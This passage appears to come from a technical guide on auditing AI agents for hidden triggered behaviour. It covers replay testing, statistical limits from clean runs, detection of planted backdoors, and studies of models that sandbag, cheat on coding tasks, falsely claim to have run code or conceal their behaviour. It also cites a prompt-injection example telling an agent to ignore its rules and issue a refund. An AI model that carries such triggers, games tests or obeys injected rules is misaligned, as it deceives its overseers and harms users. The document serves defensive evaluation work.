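Commercial providers may add the date to a prompt, where the tester can neither see nor remove it. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found that GPT-5 gave the correct date when asked through OpenAI's programming interface, even when he supplied his own system prompt. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports telling several models to behave as though the date were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 did so, but GPT-5 mini used the hidden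 date, 12 February, instead.

If the hidden date caused an approval, a replay on another day might end in rejection, and the tester could mistake the date's effect for sampling randomness. The tester should therefore replay a bad run on the same day. The tester should also alternate new runs of the original page with runs of the edited one, so that any change on the provider's side affects both.

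Server load can also change the answers, even at temperature 0. The replacement routines that Horace He used to prevent this are slower. In a speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with an improved version of the routines and 26 seconds with the standard software. That delay matters little for a few hundred replays, but only someone who runs the model on their own server can use the routines. For hosted models, Shah reports how often a replayed step matches the original action rather than assuming that it will.

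### Finding the decision in a long run

An agent may take dozens of steps before it does something harmful, and it often decides on the action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Replaying only the step that issues the refund would miss the earlier step where the agent decided to give it.

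To find the decision that led to the bad run, the tester restores the exact state before a step, lets the model choose again and runs the agent to the end several times. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) also recommends this over deleting the step, because deletion puts the agent in a situation it would not normally meet. Choosing again at an early step also redoes every random choice after it, so even an irrelevant early step may seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new choice still changes the outcome.

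Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how the chance of success changed over the course of failed software repair runs. They restarted each run eight times from about every fifth step to estimate the chance of success from there. Where the chance fell by at least 25 percentage points between two of these steps, they repeatedly tested the midpoint to narrow down where the fall happened. Each run took 331 restarts on average.

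Shen and colleagues could not always restart a run exactly. They repeated the recorded commands from 94 runs and compared the results with the originals, ignoring values such as times and temporary file names. The results matched for only 70 runs, and the others printed values that varied from one run to the next. A tester should therefore save the original tool results as well as the commands that produced them.

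Asking a language model to read the record was a poor substitute for measuring the chance of success at each step. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, looked for the first mistake in 47 failed runs, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most. At about two-thirds of the steps they named, the chance did not fall. These runs were failed repairs, not defections, so the models might do better where an agent writes openly about breaking a rule.

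Once a tester has found the decision, they can apply the replay and halving procedure to everything the agent had read and written by then. If the author's name already appears in the agent's notes, the tester has to change it there too. Tools with effects outside the test, such as one that merges code, have to run in a safe copy of the environment. *ReplayRCA* (2026) resets its environment to the exact state before the chosen step and runs each replay several times.

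### CHIVE, an automated version

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated much of this work. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models and edits the prompts to explain it. The research comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program, and the system works in four steps:

1. The model under test answers each prompt 30 times at temperature 1. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.
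2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30 per cent of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, which then stays fixed.
3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and a separate model applies the fixed question to every answer.
4. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. The judge also checks that the question is fair and that each edit matches its description.

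One investigation costs about one to two dollars, not counting the cost of running the model under test.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script whose randomNum function had parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

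The agent also tried similar names. "Upper" and "lower" still caused the mistake, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The cause was therefore a class of names that suggest a range, which matches the table's prediction for a fixed trigger. In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. Changing that default stopped the behaviour.

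Thirty answers on each side are enough for effects this large. For smaller ones, the smallest difference that a test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting near a rate of one half is about

2.8 × √(2 × 0.25/30) = 0.36

or 36 percentage points. With ten answers on each side, it is about 63 points. CHIVE counts an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and uses edits that move it by at most 15 as negative examples. A tester should not read the second result as proof of no effect. If an edit really moves the rate by 25 points, the measured difference will be 15 points or less about one time in five.

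CHIVE's selection of cases also affects what it can find. Karvonen and colleagues removed cases in which a small change of wording, such as renaming a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna, altered the answer for no apparent reason. A rule triggered by a particular detail of the input would look much like this, so their final results give little information about how common such rules are. The minimum rate of 30 per cent excludes behaviour that occurs only rarely when a given prompt is replayed, but behaviour that few prompts trigger would still qualify if it recurred on every replay.

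### Predicting the effect of an edit without running it

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's results to test three tools for interpreting a model's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 points. It had either the text alone or the text and up to five uses of one tool.

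None of the tools helped. The table gives the results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts, including results with two other models as the predictor. The score is the chance that the predictor assigns a higher probability to an edit that works than to one that does not, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Text only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
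|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The tools usually described both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that worked, the natural-language autoencoder identified the detail as the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6 per cent of cases. The researchers also tried other settings and had Claude Fable 5 work on the prompts overnight, without success.

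Karvonen and colleagues point out that a tester who can run the model does not need to predict the effect of an edit. Tools that read the model's activations are most useful when no clean edit exists, for example when someone wants to know whether a model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. Most of CHIVE's behaviours were also simple, and more sophisticated ones might leave clearer traces in the activations. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence until better results appear.

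Training a model to predict the effects of edits on its own behaviour worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. On new CHIVE cases, both predicted nearly as well as Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversations. The training also carried over to a different task, in which a user added an opinion to a question about who was in the wrong. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82 per cent of the cases where the answer changed and in 9 per cent of those where it did not. The larger model still missed most of the changes. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) later used CHIVE data to train an observer model to predict the rate after an edit.

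The trained models showed no sign of special knowledge about themselves. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The models were also trained to write free-form explanations of their behaviour. These helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

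## When nothing is found

Suppose a tester gives an agent 30,000 independent inputs, each with a flaw that the agent can recognise, and the agent rejects them all. If the true approval rate were 0.01 per cent, the test would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one approval. The tester can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate for inputs of that kind is below about 0.01 per cent.

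If n independent runs produce no case, the exact 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which the rule of 3 approximates as 3/n. An agent with a rate above this limit would complete n runs without a case less than 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean that the tested agent has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely a high rate was before the test.

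The true rate may be zero or just below the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of the rate. Even a low limit allows many cases if the agent handles many requests.

| Inputs without a case | Upper limit | Cases a day allowed, at 1 million such requests a day | Cases a year allowed, at 200 such requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 73 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 7 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.7 |
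| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 0.07 |

"Such requests" are requests with a recognisable flaw, so the company should count those and not all its code changes.

If a tester finds an approval, has the developers fix it and then reruns the same inputs, this limit does not apply to the second run. A clean result mostly shows that the fix works on those inputs, so the tester needs new inputs to calculate a new limit.

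### Why the real limit may be higher

The limit assumes that the inputs are independent. If the 30,000 pages are 100 variants each of 300 flawed changes, and all variants of a change get the same verdict, the limit rises from 0.01 to 1 per cent. At a million requests a day, 1 per cent is 10,000 cases. The correct limit may lie between these two, but a test with no approvals cannot show where, because measuring how closely variants agree requires at least a few approvals. The tester should therefore report both limits.

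The limit also rises if real inputs differ from those in the test. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test. For example, one page layout might make up 1 per cent of the test but 20 per cent of real requests. If no other kind of input has a larger ratio, k is 20 and the limit rises from 0.01 to 0.2 per cent.

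Leaving a kind of input out of the test altogether is worse. If 1 per cent of real flawed changes are in a programming language that the tester left out, the agent could approve all of them and still pass. The overall limit is then about 1.01 per cent, and testing more pages of other kinds can't bring it below 1 per cent. Drawing the test from recent requests reduces this risk, but the mix of requests and the model can both change later.

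A detail that never varies in the test creates the same problem. If every page is dated 2026, the test will miss the 2027 trigger from the earlier example, and the limit may stop being correct on 1 January 2027. A report of a clean result should therefore list the details that the tester held fixed.

When an automated judge grades the answers, the tester also has to allow for bad answers it misses. If the judge catches only half of all bad answers, the limit doubles.

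### Running the test on models with known behaviours

Finding nothing means little if the test could not have found the behaviour. To check this, the tester can run the same test on models known to have hidden behaviours and report the share of those behaviours it finds. Someone else should choose the behaviours, so that the tester cannot design the test around them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models that testers can use for this. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to show one of 14 behaviours and to avoid admitting it, with four training recipes for each behaviour. One behaviour is to give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. A perturbation test that varies the user's employer should find it.

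To compare auditing tools, they had an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examine each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best extra tool, which wrote many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse than the best prompting tools.

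The investigator rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic through ordinary chat. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of comparing employers. Testers of the code-review agent could use the same method to find details worth varying.

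A clean result is more reassuring when the test finds a larger share of the hidden behaviours in the collection. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has a hidden behaviour like those. If the test finds 58 per cent of such behaviours, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5 per cent. If it finds only 22 per cent, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8 per cent.

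To make the share found more trustworthy, the tester should confirm that each planted behaviour appears when its trigger is present. Otherwise, the test may miss a behaviour because the model doesn't have it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened AuditBench models for this reason before using seven of them. The tester should also include clean models, because a test that flags every model would be credited with finding every planted behaviour. Small collections give imprecise estimates. Finding 10 of 14 behaviours, for example, is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 42 to 92 per cent.

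For fixed triggers, testers can use the language-switching models that Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) present in *Gaperon*. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* uses these models partly because their planted Latin phrases work reliably. A tester can hide the real phrase among similar fake ones and check that the test identifies it. This shows whether the test detects a trigger that is among the phrases tried. It doesn't show whether the tester would have thought to try that phrase, and a list of 10,000 Latin words gives a trillion possible three-word phrases.

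Neither collection is designed to include an input-keyed rule, but a tester can imitate one without training a model. A small program passes each page to the agent and returns the agent's answer, except that it returns "approve" whenever the ticket number leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 5,000. A test on 3,000 pages with evenly spread ticket numbers should catch this in about 45 per cent of runs. If it catches the rule much less often, the ticket numbers probably vary too little or the software is losing results.

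### Why success on planted behaviours may not carry over

How researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, the easiest and hardest training recipes covered the same 14 behaviours, but the investigator's average success across all tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. The easiest models had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and the hardest from sample conversations followed by stronger training against confessing. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) also found that the results of interpretability tools on planted behaviours depend strongly on the training method.

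Behaviours that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a behaviour from ordinary training may be more spread out. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that researchers can learn little about capable, naturally trained models from a model with a planted behaviour that has lost its general abilities. Few of the earlier studies it lists measured whether their models could still chat normally.

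But ordinary failures can also be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to conceal them. OLMo 2 complied with harmful requests under many formatting instructions, so a tester did not have to guess one exact phrase. The share of planted failures that testers find could therefore be higher or lower than the share of ordinary failures they would find. Testers can add documented failures of ordinary models to their collection, such as OLMo 2's reaction to word limits, but these will tend to be the easier ones to find, since somebody already has.

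### Comparing the model's activations with a clean model's

A test that relies on prompts alone can find a behaviour only if one of them triggers it. Tests that use the model's weights or activations might not need such a prompt. Interpretability tools did not help predict the effect of edits in the CHIVE study, but detecting that a model has a hidden behaviour may be easier.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* starts with a public model, the anchor, that the tester assumes is clean. The tester trains the anchor to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts do not contain a trigger, the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not its reaction to a trigger. The tester then gives both models a varied set of prompts and looks for prompts where their activations still differ.

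The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. They scored how well the method ranked the groups related to the hidden behaviour, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking.

| Suspect models | Ranking score | Score for a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Eight with planted triggers | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| One that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 |
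| One that cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method can flag prompts that resemble a trigger without setting it off. One model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. A tester who didn't know the trigger could have roughly worked it out from these prompts.

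The results were much weaker for censorship, the one behaviour in the table that came from companies' own models. The study gives no false-alarm rate for clean models. Its threshold marks the top 5 per cent of groups, so about 26 of the 518 will exceed it in any model, and a person has to decide whether those groups have anything in common. The anchor must be clean and fairly similar to the suspect, since two models that refuse requests differently will diverge on sensitive prompts anyway. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

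This method would probably miss an input-keyed rule. The researchers warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence", and they do not expect the method to locate an arbitrary memorised trigger from ordinary prompts, because such a trigger has no related topics that would reveal it. An agent that calculates a remainder for every ticket number might differ from the anchor on all code-review pages, which would at least draw attention to those pages. But if the ordinary prompts included such pages, the anchor could learn the calculation too, and the difference would disappear. Nobody has tested either possibility.

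Looking for unusual activity inside the model may also miss a trigger that works through the same parts the model normally uses. In the Gaperon models, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most important for the trigger with the ten most important for ordinary language choice. Between three and six heads were on both lists.

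### Training the model to report its own behaviour

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* trains a fine-tuned model to describe what it has learned. The tester runs the model on up to 500 examples from its fine-tuning data and on an equal number of neutral prompts, then calculates the average difference in activations. Next, the tester trains a small add-on that keeps this difference active while the model answers questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" The training also keeps the model from acting out the behaviour instead of describing it, for example answering in French rather than mentioning that it does so.

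The researchers tried this on seven versions of Qwen3-14B with planted behaviours and one control without any. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one answer described the target behaviour. For the control, the target was a harmless tendency towards thorough answers. The average success rate was 66 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains one add-on for use on many models.

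False reports were common. A language model graded 29 per cent of all answers as confidently describing the wrong behaviour, about half the 59 per cent for the earlier method. Independent raters found a smaller improvement, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. A tester who does not know the true behaviour would have to check each of these claims.

Even the correct reports often included an invented trigger, such as a user's greeting in Spanish. For the code-review agent, a report that it sometimes approves flawed changes would be a useful warning but would not show which ticket numbers trigger the approvals. None of the seven behaviours followed an input-keyed rule. The method would also have difficulty detecting a rule that rarely applied, because it averages over the fine-tuning data. If one example in 10,000 showed the behaviour, a random 500 would have a 5 per cent chance of containing it. In the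 experiments, at least 30 per cent of the examples showed the behaviour. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which the buyer of a finished model rarely has.

### Measuring how readily the model learns the behaviour

The tester of the code-review agent knows which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. Kane and colleagues' method suits this situation. They train the model on examples that openly show the suspected behaviour, but change only a small random share of the trainable parameters, typically 3 to 25 per cent. They expect a model to pick up the behaviour more easily if it already has it somewhere.

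To test this, the researchers built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers, and five matching models that never did. Ten prompting attacks drew out the misbehaviour equally often from both groups. When the researchers trained 5 per cent of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour misbehaved more than its match in all five pairs.

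The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run, but it showed no sign of this on the researchers' test prompts. After they trained 5 per cent of the parameters, the model showed the behaviour 64 per cent as strongly as it did after they trained all of them. For two comparison behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that caused the false claims but none that caused the other two.

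The tester has to train the right share of the parameters, because training too few teaches the model nothing and training too many hides the difference. The tester also needs another model or other behaviours for comparison. The study gives no general false-alarm rate and does not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The method might detect an input-keyed rule, because it does not require an input that triggers the behaviour. But if the rule applies to one page in 10,000, training may have left too faint a trace to measure, and no experiment has tested this.

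### A theoretical limit

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient black-box test can find some planted triggers. This result applies to triggers hidden on purpose. Nobody planted OLMo 2's reaction to word limits or Claude Haiku 4.5's denial of correct sums, and researchers found both by sending prompts.

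A test that finds no cases of the behaviour still puts an upper limit on how often it occurs on inputs like those tested. That limit holds whatever causes the behaviour, but it does not cover requests from someone who deliberately uses a hidden trigger.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives another reason to separate planted triggers from ordinary failures. It proves that if a model learns a rule only from the labels of its training examples, anyone with access to the model and as many representative labelled examples could learn the rule as well. In the experiments, four models learned a rule that depended on one number in a list. When the rule mixed all the numbers, they memorised many of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Rules that scramble the input most thoroughly may therefore be hard for a model to pick up from examples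 by accident. But the proof does not help a tester who has found nothing, because that tester has no examples of the behaviour to learn from.

### A model statement

With invented results for the 5,000-run budget, a clean result for the code-review agent could read as follows:

> From 1 to 4 September 2026, the test team ran the code-review agent on 600 flawed changes from the company's past repairs, using the company's model version, system prompt and temperature. The team ran five variants of each change once, varying the author, weekday, date (from 2024 to 2029), ticket number and layout. The agent approved none of these 3,000 variants, and none in 720 further runs with exact repeats, paraphrases and unusual combinations of details. It approved 96 of 100 sound changes, so it does not simply reject everything. If variants of the same change behave independently, the agent approves fewer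 than 0.1 per cent of flawed changes of this kind, with 95 per cent confidence. If they always get the same verdict, the limit is 0.5 per cent. The company receives about 200 flawed changes a day, so these limits allow about 6 and 30 wrong approvals a month respectively. The limits would be too low if current flawed changes differ from past repairs in a way that affects the agent. To check the test itself, a colleague outside the team planted 12 triggers in copies of the agent. The test found 9 of them, missed 3 that were single ticket numbers, and raised no alarm on 4 copies without a trigger. All inputs were Python code shorter than 300 lines, so the result does not cover other languages or longer inputs, nor does it cover later versions of the model or flaws that the agent cannot recognise. The team has kept every input and answer, and anyone who doubts the result can rerun the test or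 propose a detail that it did not vary.
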